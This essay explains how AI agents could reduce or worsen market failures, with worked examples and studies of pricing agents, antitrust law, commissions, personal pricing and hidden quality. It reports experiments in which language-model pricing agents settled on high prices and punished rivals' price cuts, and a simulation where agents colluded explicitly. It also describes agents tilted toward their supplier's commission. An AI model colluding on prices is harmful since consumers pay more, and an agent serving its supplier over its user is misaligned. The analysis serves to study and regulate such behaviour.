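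Suppose these are also the passengers' own values. If the other car takes the motorway, a faithful car gets 3 by taking it too and 2 by taking the beach road. If the other car takes the beach road, a faithful car gets 6 on the motorway. Both cars therefore take the motorway, and their passengers get a total of 6 instead of the 8 they would have got if the cars had split up. Both passengers would be better off if one car took the beach road and the other paid it between 1 and 3, but the cars need some way to agree on the payment and enforce it.

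Sourbut and colleagues show that losses of this kind can be arbitrarily large even when each agent is perfectly aligned with its operator and responds as well as possible to the others. For example, suppose two agents each get 99 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 100. Faithful agents for selfish operators end up with 1 each, and raising the 99 and 100 increases the loss without limit. They conclude that good outcomes generally require agents that can cooperate with one another as well as serve their operators.

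### Programs that read each other

Software may be able to cooperate in a way that people can't. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. A program could cooperate if the other program is identical and refuse otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither gains by switching, because it would refuse to cooperate with any other program. In the last example, both players would get 99, while a player who switched would get at most 1.

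The two cars could use the same idea by each running a program that checks whether the other car's program is identical. If it is, the cars use a shared random number to decide which one takes the beach road. If it isn't, the program takes the motorway. When both cars run this program, each passenger gets 4 on average, and a passenger whose car switched to another program would get at most 3.

Requiring identical code is fragile, since two programs that behave the same way may differ by a single character. Later versions let each program simulate the other and respond to what it would do. But the operators still have to know that the code they are shown is the code that will run, and reading a language model's billions of parameters reveals little about its behaviour. Cooperation isn't guaranteed either, because two programs that always refuse to cooperate are also in equilibrium.

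Readable code would not solve the problem of the concealed bicycle price either. The two could trade if the seller read the buyer's agent and found its limit of £61, but a buyer who expected this could give his agent a false limit, as Ana could with the street lamp. Binding promises between agents can also harm people outside the agreement, as when rival sellers commit to keeping prices high.

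## Will faithful pricing agents keep prices high?

Rival sellers can keep prices high without a binding promise or any contact. If each expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, each may do best to leave its price alone. Economists call this tacit collusion.

In the earlier example, a company that could provide football seats to the Blues at a cost of 3 each earned the most, 9 per match, by charging 6. Now suppose two such companies compete at match after match. If each thinks only about the next match, they undercut each other until the price is close to 3, and every Blue who values a seat at more than it costs gets one. If both hold the price at 6, they share the profit of 9, and the Blues who value a seat at 5 and 4 stay at home. The deadweight loss is (5 − 3) + (4 − 3) = 3 per match.

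### When undercutting doesn't pay

Suppose $n$ firms sell the same product at the same cost, and together they earn $\Pi$ per period at the monopoly price. Each earns $\Pi/n$ as long as all of them hold that price. A firm that shaves its price takes the whole market and earns almost $\Pi$, but from the next period the others price at cost and nobody earns anything again. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, the value today of £1 of profit next period. Holding the price is at least as good as cutting it if

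$$\frac{\Pi}{n}\,(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots) = \frac{\Pi}{n(1-\delta)} \ge \Pi, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad \delta \ge 1-\frac1n.$$

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep prices high, and ten firms need at least 0.9. In the football example, each of two companies can earn 4.5 at every match by keeping the price high, or 9 at one match by undercutting. With ten companies, each would earn only 0.9 at every match by keeping the price high, but could still earn 9 once by undercutting. The threat to price at cost after that is credible, because once everyone else prices at cost, no firm can earn more by charging a different price.

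The discount factor depends mostly on how long rivals take to react. If they take $k$ periods to react to a price cut, the cheating firm earns $\Pi$ for $k$ periods, and the condition becomes $\delta^k \ge 1 - 1/n$. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, two firms can hold the monopoly price if each reacts to a cut within about seven years, and ten firms can if each reacts within about 13 months. If agents check one another's prices daily, the condition holds for up to about 3,800 firms. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that automated repricing has moved competition to "machine timescales" and tied monitoring to retaliation.

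In practice, 3,800 sellers are unlikely to collude. The formula assumes that everyone can see a price cut, that no new seller enters and that the firms have already settled on a price. Discounts quoted privately to each buyer would be harder for rivals to detect. But the calculation suggests that impatience rarely prevents collusion among agents that monitor prices closely and react quickly.

The harder problem is coordinating on a price. If two companies can hold a price of 6, they can hold 4 or 5 in the same way, and pricing at cost forever is also an equilibrium. Human cartels choose a price by talking, but separate agents have to find one through the prices they set. A company that raises its price to 6 while its rival stays at 4 sells nothing until the rival follows. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory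 shows which prices firms could sustain but not which ones they will reach, so finding that out takes experiments.

### Learning algorithms and petrol stations

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much each price earns in each situation, usually picks the price with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. Two such programs, with no instruction to collude, learned to charge high prices and to punish a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several periods.

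Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the game and tested directly for punishment. They copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price and compared the two versions. In the next period the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much and the firm that had cut first lost money, which is the kind of response the theory requires.

Few firms would use these programs in their current form, because the programs take a long time to train and competitors can exploit them. Results also differ between learning methods. Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded one particular method had competitive prices.

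The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that it raised margins only where all local competitors adopted it. They had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in pricing, so they may have misclassified some. But cost savings or better forecasting should have helped a station whatever its neighbours did, so softer competition is a more likely explanation.

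*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites work by Calder-Wang and Kim on American apartment rents as part of the growing evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices. Adams and colleagues found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, although these firms may differ from others in many ways.

### What language models charge

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learners with language models, which can set prices without special training. In their main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents could not communicate with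 each other.

Each unit cost 1 to make. If both firms had cared only about current profit, they would have charged 1.47, the one-period price. That price is above cost because the products differ slightly, so a firm that charges more than its rival keeps some customers. A monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the pricing agents' instructions, running each 21 times. The first told agents not to do anything that would "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices were too high under both versions. They averaged 1.69 under the second and were much higher under the first, where agents earned close to monopoly profits. The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information, because when agents with the first version were asked whether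 a lower price would usually sell more, they agreed all 20 times.

A third version of the prompt, based on the second, said that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit. The average price stayed at 1.69. The agents may still have followed their instructions, since two firms can collude with a discount factor of 0.5 and the prompt didn't specify how strong the preference was.

The August 2026 version of the paper includes 21 runs with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the first instructions. The average price was 1.79, and average profit was 27.2, compared with 22.3 at the one-period price and 33.8 under monopoly.

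### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes, which might explain part of the change, but the opposite effects of the two kinds of sentence suggest that their content mattered.

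Fear of retaliation can keep prices high only as long as no firm cuts its price to test whether its rivals will retaliate. With the first instructions, when one firm lowered its price by 0.10, the other's price was on average only about 0.01 lower in the next period. Tran and Yu add that prices can move together even when each firm is maximizing only its current profit, because a rival's cut makes a lower price more profitable. They calculate that such a firm would lower its own price by 29 to 44 per cent of the rival's cut.

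Only one of nine prompted language models responded to a forced price cut strongly enough to count as punishing it. That model, GPT-5.2 in Fish and colleagues' set-up, matched a 10 per cent cut almost exactly. But prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of its eight sessions, and the results were too noisy to show whether a cut would have been profitable.

### How easily high prices break down

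*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and varied which agents competed with each other. It instructed "patient" agents to maximize profit over a long horizon.

| Sellers | Price above the one-period level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
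| A patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The one-period price usually falls as sellers join, so the last three percentages are measured from different baselines. With identical products, five firms would need a discount factor of only 0.8 to hold the monopoly price. The five agents therefore probably had a reason to collude but failed to find a common price in the time available. When a larger model faced a smaller one, prices ended 21 per cent above the one-period level despite the difference in ability, with the larger model leading and the smaller following.

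Bichler and colleagues found that how a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. Some of their agents read the full history of both firms' prices and chose a new price every period. When two of these agents competed, they kept prices high even in the market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Other agents saw only a summary of their own results and, every 25 or 50 periods, set how often to charge each price. When two of these competed, prices ended up near the competitive level. Either hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the one-period price, while asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference.

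In the winner-takes-all market, consumers kept 15 per cent of the surplus with the first kind of agent and 95 per cent with the second. But consumers in that market buy the same amount at any price up to the ceiling, so the high prices transferred money to sellers without causing deadweight loss. In a market where consumers could choose not to buy, the first kind of agent destroyed 12.9 per cent of the welfare available at the one-period price, and the second kind destroyed 0.8 per cent.

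Adding sellers did not reliably restore competition either. In single runs with the first kind of agent, three sellers repeatedly raised prices and undercut one another, while four settled at the ceiling. One run of each is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but the contrast with Keppo and colleagues' results makes it risky to rely on any particular number of competitors to keep prices down.

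Agents can also divide a market without raising a price directly. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two firms choose how much of two products to make. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs were reversed. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only producer of one product and never went back to making the other, although doing so would have raised its profit at first. Consumers' surplus was about 73 per cent of its level without cooperation.

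This harmed consumers much more than efficiency. If each firm became a monopolist in the product it makes more cheaply, consumers would lose a third of their surplus, but total surplus would fall by only about 3 per cent. Most of the consumers' loss would become profit, and no firm would make a product that its rival could make for less.

### Fidelity or failure?

A high price serves the operator only if a lower one would earn less after rivals react. Many pricing programs charge high prices for reasons that don't serve the operator.

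One way pricing software can keep prices high is by misreading demand. Suppose each of two firms sells $100 - 2p + r$ units at no cost, where $p$ is its own price and $r$ is its rival's. The one-period equilibrium price is 33.3. Suppose also that each firm's software ignores the rival, and the two prices happen to rise and fall together. Each program's sales data then fit $100 - p$, so it calculates a best price of 50, which is what a monopolist would charge. But if one firm cut its price to 37.5 while the other stayed at 50, its profit would rise from 2,500 to 2,812.5, and the other program has no rule for punishing the cut. Both programs are therefore failing their operators, even though both operators earn more than they would at 33.3.

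Prices can also stay high because learning programs explore too little. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Abada and Lambin in which forcing the programs to try more prices made the market more competitive. They also describe trading programs that abandoned aggressive trades after a few unlucky results. Tran and Yu reproduced this problem with Q-learners in a simulated financial market. The traders held back almost as much as a cartel would, but when one traded more aggressively, it made more money and the other never reacted.

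Language models can make even cruder mistakes. An untrained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, charged so far above the monopoly price that it earned 13 per cent of the profit available at the one-period price. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts of money by ten, which should make no difference because it only changes the currency unit, the larger Qwen3-8B chose very different prices relative to the benchmarks.

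The same researchers then trained copies of the small model against different rivals. Copies facing a rival that always matched their last price learned to charge the monopoly price, while those facing a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts. Two copies of either kind could earn the same high profits when they met. But undercutting was profitable against the first kind, which never retaliated. Against the second kind, a 10 per cent cut lost money in four of nine training runs, though cuts of up to 5 per cent still tended to be profitable.

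So replacing today's agents with perfectly faithful ones would lower some high prices and help sustain others. Where high prices rest on habit or error, a faithful agent would cut its price when that would raise its operator's profit. In Bichler and colleagues' study, agents less inclined to set high prices undercut standard learning programs and took 71 to 72 per cent of the industry's profit. Where rivals would retaliate against a cut, a faithful agent would hold its price, and retaliate against rivals' cuts, if that served its operator.

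A faithful agent can also have a reason to keep prices high when nobody threatens it. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* describes a result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which one firm uses a standard learning program, the other chooses the best response to how that program learns, and prices end up above the competitive level. The second firm's agent may be faithful, because a learner facing high prices will charge high prices too.

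Whether faithful agents make the failure worse also depends on the people they replace. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills overestimated the gain from undercutting, started more price wars and earned less. Agents that corrected this mistake would increase the firms' profits, but customers would pay higher prices. If the managers were already colluding, the agents would continue a loss that already existed.

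### If the operator wants the law obeyed

Some colluding agents are plainly acting against the law. In Vending-Bench Arena, an Andon Labs simulation in which language models run competing vending machines, the agents could communicate directly and, according to Fish and colleagues, used this to collude. An agent whose operator wanted to obey the law would have refused any agreement on prices.

But a ban on agreements does not cover tacit collusion. Two shops whose agents read each other's public prices and stop undercutting have made no agreement, so a law-abiding operator's agent may still charge the monopoly price. To prevent this, the operator would have to want its agent to do more than obey the law, for example to set prices as if rivals would never react. In the football example, one such company would end the collusion if it could supply all the seats, but it would give up its 4.5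 per match.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three ways of lowering prices in Fish and colleagues' game, using DeepSeek-V3.1. Without any intervention, agents given the first instructions set prices 57 per cent of the way from the one-period price to the monopoly price. Agents given the second instructions already charged slightly less than the one-period price, so the original result was weaker with this model. A warning in the prompt that the market was being monitored reduced the 57 per cent to 24 per cent. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits, without telling them why, reduced it to 8 per cent. Adding a third seller that chose prices at random around the one-period price for two sellers pushed the other two below the one-period price for three.

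Each combination of treatment and instructions had only seven runs, so the ranking is tentative. Still, a faithful agent should respond to damages because its operator pays them, whereas a warning matters only if the operator fears a penalty or cares about the rule.

Damages may have to be large to end collusion between patient firms. Suppose the two football companies each expect to pay $f$ per match as long as the price stays at 6. Holding the price still beats cutting it if

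$$\frac{4.5-f}{1-\delta} \ge 9.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, this remains true until $f$ reaches 4.41, or 98 per cent of each company's profit. If the authorities catch one cartel in five, the damages must be almost five times the profit. Damages that rise with the price could help before they reach that size, by making a lower collusive price more attractive. Garra's scheme follows a model by Joseph Harrington in which such damages reduce the price a cartel eventually settles on, while fixed fines do not.

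### Why a law about agreements struggles

American law prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination that still requires some contact or understanding between firms. Courts look for evidence such as meetings, messages and promises. Agents that learn only from public prices leave no such evidence. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein's warning that a firm may not even know what strategy its algorithm has learned. Asking the agent may not reveal collusion either. In October 2024, GPT-4 told the researchers that it would not help them collude with other sellers.

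A law against high prices would be hard to apply. A court would have to know the competitive price, and a high price may only reflect high costs. The court would also need to tell the firm what to do differently. An order to ignore competitors' prices would forbid ordinary competition, such as lowering a price to match a rival's.

An authority could test a pricing agent in a way it can't test a human manager. It could copy the agent, force a rival to cut its price and see whether the agent retaliates, as Tran and Yu did. This would help to show whether a high price is enforced by retaliation or is simply a mistake. The difference matters because better software might correct the mistake but make the enforcement more effective. Even so, retaliation would not prove an agreement.

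Enforcement has gone furthest where competitors share a supplier. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of private data from competing landlords. The settlement the department proposed in November 2025 would bar the software from using rivals' current private data to set rents, and from training on such data until it is at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the case. But in Bichler and colleagues' experiments, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price sometimes learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, which suggests a limit to what restricting data can achieve.

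Firms can't escape liability by blaming the software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Both positions hold firms responsible for unlawful agreements made through their software, but neither makes tacit collusion an unlawful agreement.

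California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting its recommendations. It also makes lawsuits harder to dismiss at an early stage. A pricing agent that two shops subscribe to might meet the definition, but a claimant would still have to prove an agreement or coercion.

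## What if a few firms own the agents or know what each buyer would pay?

A seller with no close rival can keep its price high without colluding. AI could produce more such sellers, because a leading model is expensive to build and cheap to run. AI could also help sellers learn how much each buyer is willing to pay, which changes the size of the loss and who bears it.

### The cost of building a model

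Most agents run on foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Shahidi and colleagues note that training one has a high fixed cost, while the costs of operating an agent are mostly variable. As with the factory that cost 10 to open, a developer can't recover the fixed cost of a model by charging only what it costs to run.

Suppose customers would pay $100 - Q$ for the Qth subscription to an agent, each subscription costs 20 to serve, and training the model costs 1,200. At a price of 20, the company would sell 80 subscriptions and lose the 1,200 it spent on training. At 40, it would sell 60 and break even. Its most profitable price is 60, at which it sells 40 and makes 400 after paying for training. The other 40 subscriptions it could have sold at a price of 20 would have been worth 800 more to customers than they cost to serve, so the deadweight loss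 is 800. At the break-even price, the deadweight loss would be 200.

A rival couldn't easily bring the price down. Two companies would have to spend a total of 2,400 on training, but at any single price, revenue in this market exceeds the cost of serving customers by at most 1,600, so one of them would eventually leave.

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described the market for foundation models in 2024 as fiercely competitive, but said that economies of scale and scope could concentrate it later. They worried mainly that one company might come to dominate the market, or that companies that own several stages of the supply chain, such as cloud computing, models and the products built on them, might use their position at one stage to weaken rivals at another.

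Some agent suppliers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, train their own models, while others, such as Harvey and Sierra, adapt other firms' models. Shahidi and colleagues expect that if owning the model turns out to be essential, the market for agents will become about as concentrated as the market for models. But software costs almost nothing to copy, so good agents won't be scarce the way good human negotiators are. This should keep agents' prices down unless they perform better with more computing power. In that case, people may pay more when more is at stake, and some of the spending will cancel out. If both sides in a £10,000 dispute spend £500 on extra computing power and neither gains an advantage, they have wasted £1,000 between them.

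In 2025, Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton examined how market power among AI suppliers affects the gains from AI adoption in other industries. The translator in the earlier example charges 50 and could earn 45 elsewhere. If an AI translation costs 10 to produce and its only supplier charges 44, the client switches and saves 6, the translator loses 5 and the supplier earns 34. The switch is efficient, but the client and the translator together gain only 1. A second translator, who would accept 30 for the same job, keeps her client by charging less than 44, although the AI could have done the work for 20 less than her time is worth. A high price for AI therefore slows its adoption and gives most of the gains to the supplier.

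### Agents that serve their supplier

A shopper can bring her own agent to a marketplace or use the one the marketplace provides. Shahidi and colleagues call the second kind "bowling-shoe" agents, because the customer borrows them on the premises. A marketplace's agent can use data that outsiders can't see, but it may favour the marketplace and make it harder to shop elsewhere. An agent from an outside company can also have a conflict of interest if sellers pay that company.

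A shopper is choosing between two pairs of headphones, each of which costs 25 to make. The first is worth 50 to her and sells for 30. The second is worth 45 to her and sells for 32, and its maker pays the agent's supplier a commission of 5. An agent that serves the shopper buys the first pair. If the agent serves its supplier instead, it buys the second, which leaves her 7 worse off. The extra 2 she pays is a transfer, but the other 5 is waste, because the second pair costs just as much to make and is worth less to her.

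A commission can cause a deadweight loss even if the agent always picks what is best for its user. Suppose many sellers offer the same product at a cost of 20 per unit, buyers would pay $100 - Q$ for the Qth unit, and shopping agents have made the sellers compete until the price is 20. One company supplies all the agents and charges sellers a commission on each sale. If the commission is 10, sellers have to charge 30, they sell 70 units instead of 80, and the deadweight loss is 50. But the company earns most with a commission of 40, which raises the price to 60 and the loss to 800. The price and loss are the same as if a single seller had the market to itself, because the company now has the market power that the sellers lost.

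Competition between agent suppliers may not keep commissions down. A seller that wants to reach one supplier's users has to pay that supplier, whatever the others charge. If the seller also charges every buyer the same price, people whose agents take low commissions help pay for the high commissions of other agents, and nobody saves money by switching.

Shahidi and colleagues think many agents could end up free and funded by advertising, like search engines. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the ads, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would stay free of ads. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September, and according to UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*,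 Mark Zuckerberg expects the company to receive a small commission on purchases. If every shop paid the same commission, Meta would have no reason to favor one shop over another, but it would still have a reason to want users to buy something.

### When a marketplace shuts agents out

Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September 2026, so Muse can't shop there. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see users' passwords or payment methods.

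Amazon was also in court with Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent from the site. The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the ban on 4 August. The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law, because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). They also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

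The ruling didn't give agents a general right to enter shops. Amazon filed an amended complaint in September that relied more on contract law. On 1 December, a judge dismissed some of the amended claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). A company can also block an agent by technical means without suing, as Amazon did with Muse.

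Advertising gives Amazon a strong reason to resist outside shopping agents. Amazon takes in $68.6 billion from advertising, nearly a tenth of its revenue, and Perplexity argued that Amazon objected to Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its ads, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. In November 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon and Meta were discussing ending the block, with advertising and search results among the main issues. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that outside agents would have to offer "a fair exchange of value", according to AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy*.

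Whether such a deal is efficient depends on what the payment is for. Agents use Amazon's servers, and an agent could read Amazon's product reviews and then buy from Walmart. A fee equal to the cost of serving agents would stop them from visiting too much, and a somewhat higher fee might keep Amazon collecting reviews. A fee that replaced lost advertising revenue would work more like the commission in the earlier example, since sellers or shoppers would pay it on every sale.

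How much the block weakens competition is also unclear. Walmart and Best Buy have agreed to work with Muse, so its users can still compare some large shops. Jassy said in October that few customers buy through outside agents, because doing so isn't yet better or more convenient than going to the shop directly. He has an interest in the question, but if he is right, the dispute has had little effect on prices so far. (Andrey Fradkin, one of Shahidi's co-authors, also works for Amazon.)

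### A different price for each buyer

The football company left its fourth seat empty because it had to charge everyone the same price. If it had known what each Blue would pay, it could have sold that seat for less than the others.

Suppose again that buyers would pay $100 - Q$ for the Qth unit and that each unit costs 20, and ignore fixed costs for now. A single seller charges 60, which maximizes its profit of $(P-20)(100-P)$. If it could tell which buyers value the product at less than 60, it would charge them 40 and keep the price at 60 for the others. With more information, it could divide buyers into smaller groups, until each buyer paid what the product was worth to them.

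| What the seller knows | Units sold | Profit | Buyers' gain | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only total demand | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Whether a buyer's value is above or below 60 | 60 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Which of four equal bands between 20 and 100 it falls in | 70 | 2,500 | 650 | 50 |
| The exact value | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |

The deadweight loss shrinks at each step. Buyers gain from the first step, because some of them get a product they couldn't afford before and nobody pays more. After that, they start to lose. When the seller knows exactly what each buyer would pay, the outcome is efficient, but buyers are no better off than if they hadn't traded.

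Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris proved in 2015 that the range of outcomes is even wider. In this example, buyers could gain anything from nothing to 1,600, depending on how the seller's information groups them, while the seller always earns at least the 1,600 it would make from a single price. So the amount a seller knows doesn't determine how much buyers gain.

As with the football tickets, Pareto efficiency is no guide to how the 3,200 should be divided. Banning perfect personal pricing would take 1,600 from the seller, give 800 of it to buyers and waste the other 800. The ban makes sense if the government thinks a pound for the buyers is worth more than two for the owners. That judgement could be reasonable if the buyers are poor and the product is a medicine, but less so if the buyers are companies and the owner is a pension fund.

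Personal prices can also make it profitable to develop products that wouldn't be profitable at a single price. If the product cost 2,000 to develop, a seller charging one price wouldn't develop it, because the seller could earn at most 1,600. A seller who knew what each buyer would pay, and charged it, would earn 3,200 and develop the product, creating a net surplus of 1,200.

But collecting the information can be wasteful. Moving from one price to perfect personal prices raises the seller's profit by 1,600 but total surplus by only 800, because the other 800 comes from the buyers. A seller would therefore be willing to spend 1,000 on tracking its customers, which would leave society 200 worse off. If AI did the same tracking for 100, society would gain 700, all of it going to the seller.

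### What sellers do now

The best field evidence comes from ZipRecruiter, a website where companies pay to advertise jobs. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) randomly offered new business customers monthly prices between $19 and $399, and used the results to estimate what different kinds of company would pay. They calculated that the best single price would earn 55 per cent more than ZipRecruiter's existing price of $99, and that personal prices would earn 19 per cent more than the best single price. More than 60 per cent of customers would pay less under personal prices than under that single price, but customers as a whole would lose. As in the table, more detailed data did not always make customers worse off. Much of the extra profit came from discovering that $99 was too low, which requires no personal data.

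Evidence about ordinary shoppers is weaker. In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered eight companies to explain how they help sellers use personal data to set prices. Its staff reported initial findings in January 2025 that pricing tools can use a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements, and that the companies studied had at least 250 clients. But the staff illustrated the practice with hypothetical examples, and the findings don't show how many people paid a different price or how large the differences were.

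Different prices for the same item don't prove personal pricing either. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative reported that volunteers using the grocery service Instacart at the same time saw different prices for about three-quarters of the items they checked, with gaps of up to 23 per cent. Instacart said it assigned the prices at random and did not use personal data. It ended the tests later that month. But a company would learn to set personal prices by running random tests like these, as the ZipRecruiter study shows.

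Existing laws mostly require disclosure. Since 2022, European Union rules have required online sellers to tell consumers when an automated system has personalized a price. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice beside such a price stating that an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. The law exempts some prices, including ride-hailing fares based only on location, and carries penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Lawmakers in several other American states have proposed banning such pricing.

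A notice explaining how the seller chose a price does not by itself help a buyer who faces a monopolist. If she values the product at 100, she gains 1 by paying 99 with or without the notice. The notice helps if she can buy elsewhere or ask for another price without revealing who she is, and an agent could do both for her automatically.

### How far can buyers' agents restore competition?

Sellers may keep their market power even when agents make it cheap to compare prices. Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that even a small cost of visiting a second shop can let many competing shops charge the monopoly price. Suppose the monopoly price is 60, every shop charges 20, and a second quote costs the buyer 1. Any shop can then raise its price to 20.99 without losing customers. The others follow, and prices keep rising in this way until they reach 60. If an agent cuts the cost of a quote from 1 to 0.01,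 each increase is smaller, but prices still reach 60.

An agent that gets several quotes at once and pays nothing for them does change the result, because each shop then knows it will lose the sale to a slightly lower price elsewhere. In the example, the price falls to 20 and the loss of 800 disappears. Real shops post many of their prices publicly, so they have always faced more price competition than the shops in Diamond's model. Yet large price differences survived even after the internet made comparison much easier. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could even widen the differences, because a user whose agent finds exactly the product she likes best is less willing to accept a cheaper substitute.

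Personal pricing can also benefit buyers when firms compete. Suppose two cafés stand at opposite ends of a mile-long street, where lunch costs 20 to make and customers, spread evenly along the street, would pay 4 to avoid walking a mile. If each café has to charge everyone the same price, both charge 24. If both know where each customer is, they compete for her individually. The customer next door to one café still pays 24, but one a quarter of a mile away pays 22 and one halfway along the street 20. Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives analysed this kind of competition in 1988. The cafés would earn more if neither could personalize prices, but each gains from personalizing whatever the other does.

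When there is only one seller, an agent protects its user mainly by concealing what the user would pay. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information for this reason. If every agent conceals this completely, the seller has to go back to a single price of 60. Buyers regain their surplus of 800, but the deadweight loss of 800 also returns, so faithful agents here make their users better off and the market failure worse.

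Selective disclosure could do better for everyone. If an agent whose user values the product at 50 could prove that the value is below 60, the seller would offer it for 40. Buyers who value it at more than 60 would stay silent and pay 60, as before. The second row of the table shows this outcome, in which both sides gain. Nageeb Ali, Greg Lewis and Shoshana Vasserman showed in 2023 that letting buyers choose what to reveal can help buyers of every type, even when they face a monopolist. But the agent needs proof, because an agent acting for someone who values the product at 90 would make the same claim. A student card may be good enough evidence for a cinema, but few people have anything similar for headphones.

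Agents could also push prices down by refusing some offers that are worth accepting. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI adviser deliberately biases its recommendations against expensive products, so that a monopolist earns more by charging less. The buyer sometimes misses a worthwhile purchase but gains more from the lower price. An agent that judged each offer on its own merits couldn't do this, because it would accept a price of 99 for something its user values at 100. The strategy works only if the seller believes the agent will stick to it. A supplier whose agents follow the same policy for millions of users can more easily convince sellers of this, but it could also use its influence over them to demand commissions.

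## Do shopping agents solve the problem of hidden quality?

The shopping agents in the last few examples knew what each product was worth to their users. But a used car may have a fault that its advertisement doesn't mention, and an agent that reads only the advertisement knows no more than the shopper. In 1970 George Akerlof showed that when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't, a market can collapse even though every sale would benefit both sides.

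### Akerlof's used cars

Suppose the quality $q$ of a used car is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2,000. The car is worth $q$ to its seller and $1.5q$ to any buyer, so every car should be sold, for an average surplus of 500 per car. Each seller knows his own car's quality, but buyers know only the range.

At a price of $p$, only owners of cars with a quality below $p$ want to sell. The cars on offer have an average quality of $p/2$, so to a buyer they are worth on average

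$$1.5 \times \frac{p}{2} = 0.75p.$$

At any price, the cars on offer are worth less to buyers, on average, than the price. If buyers offer 1,500, the average value to them of all the cars, owners who value their cars above 1,500 stay away, and the remaining cars are worth an average of 1,125 to buyers. If buyers then offer 1,125, more owners leave and the average falls to about 844. This continues until nobody trades. Economists call this process adverse selection. It also affects insurance, where the buyer often knows more than the seller.

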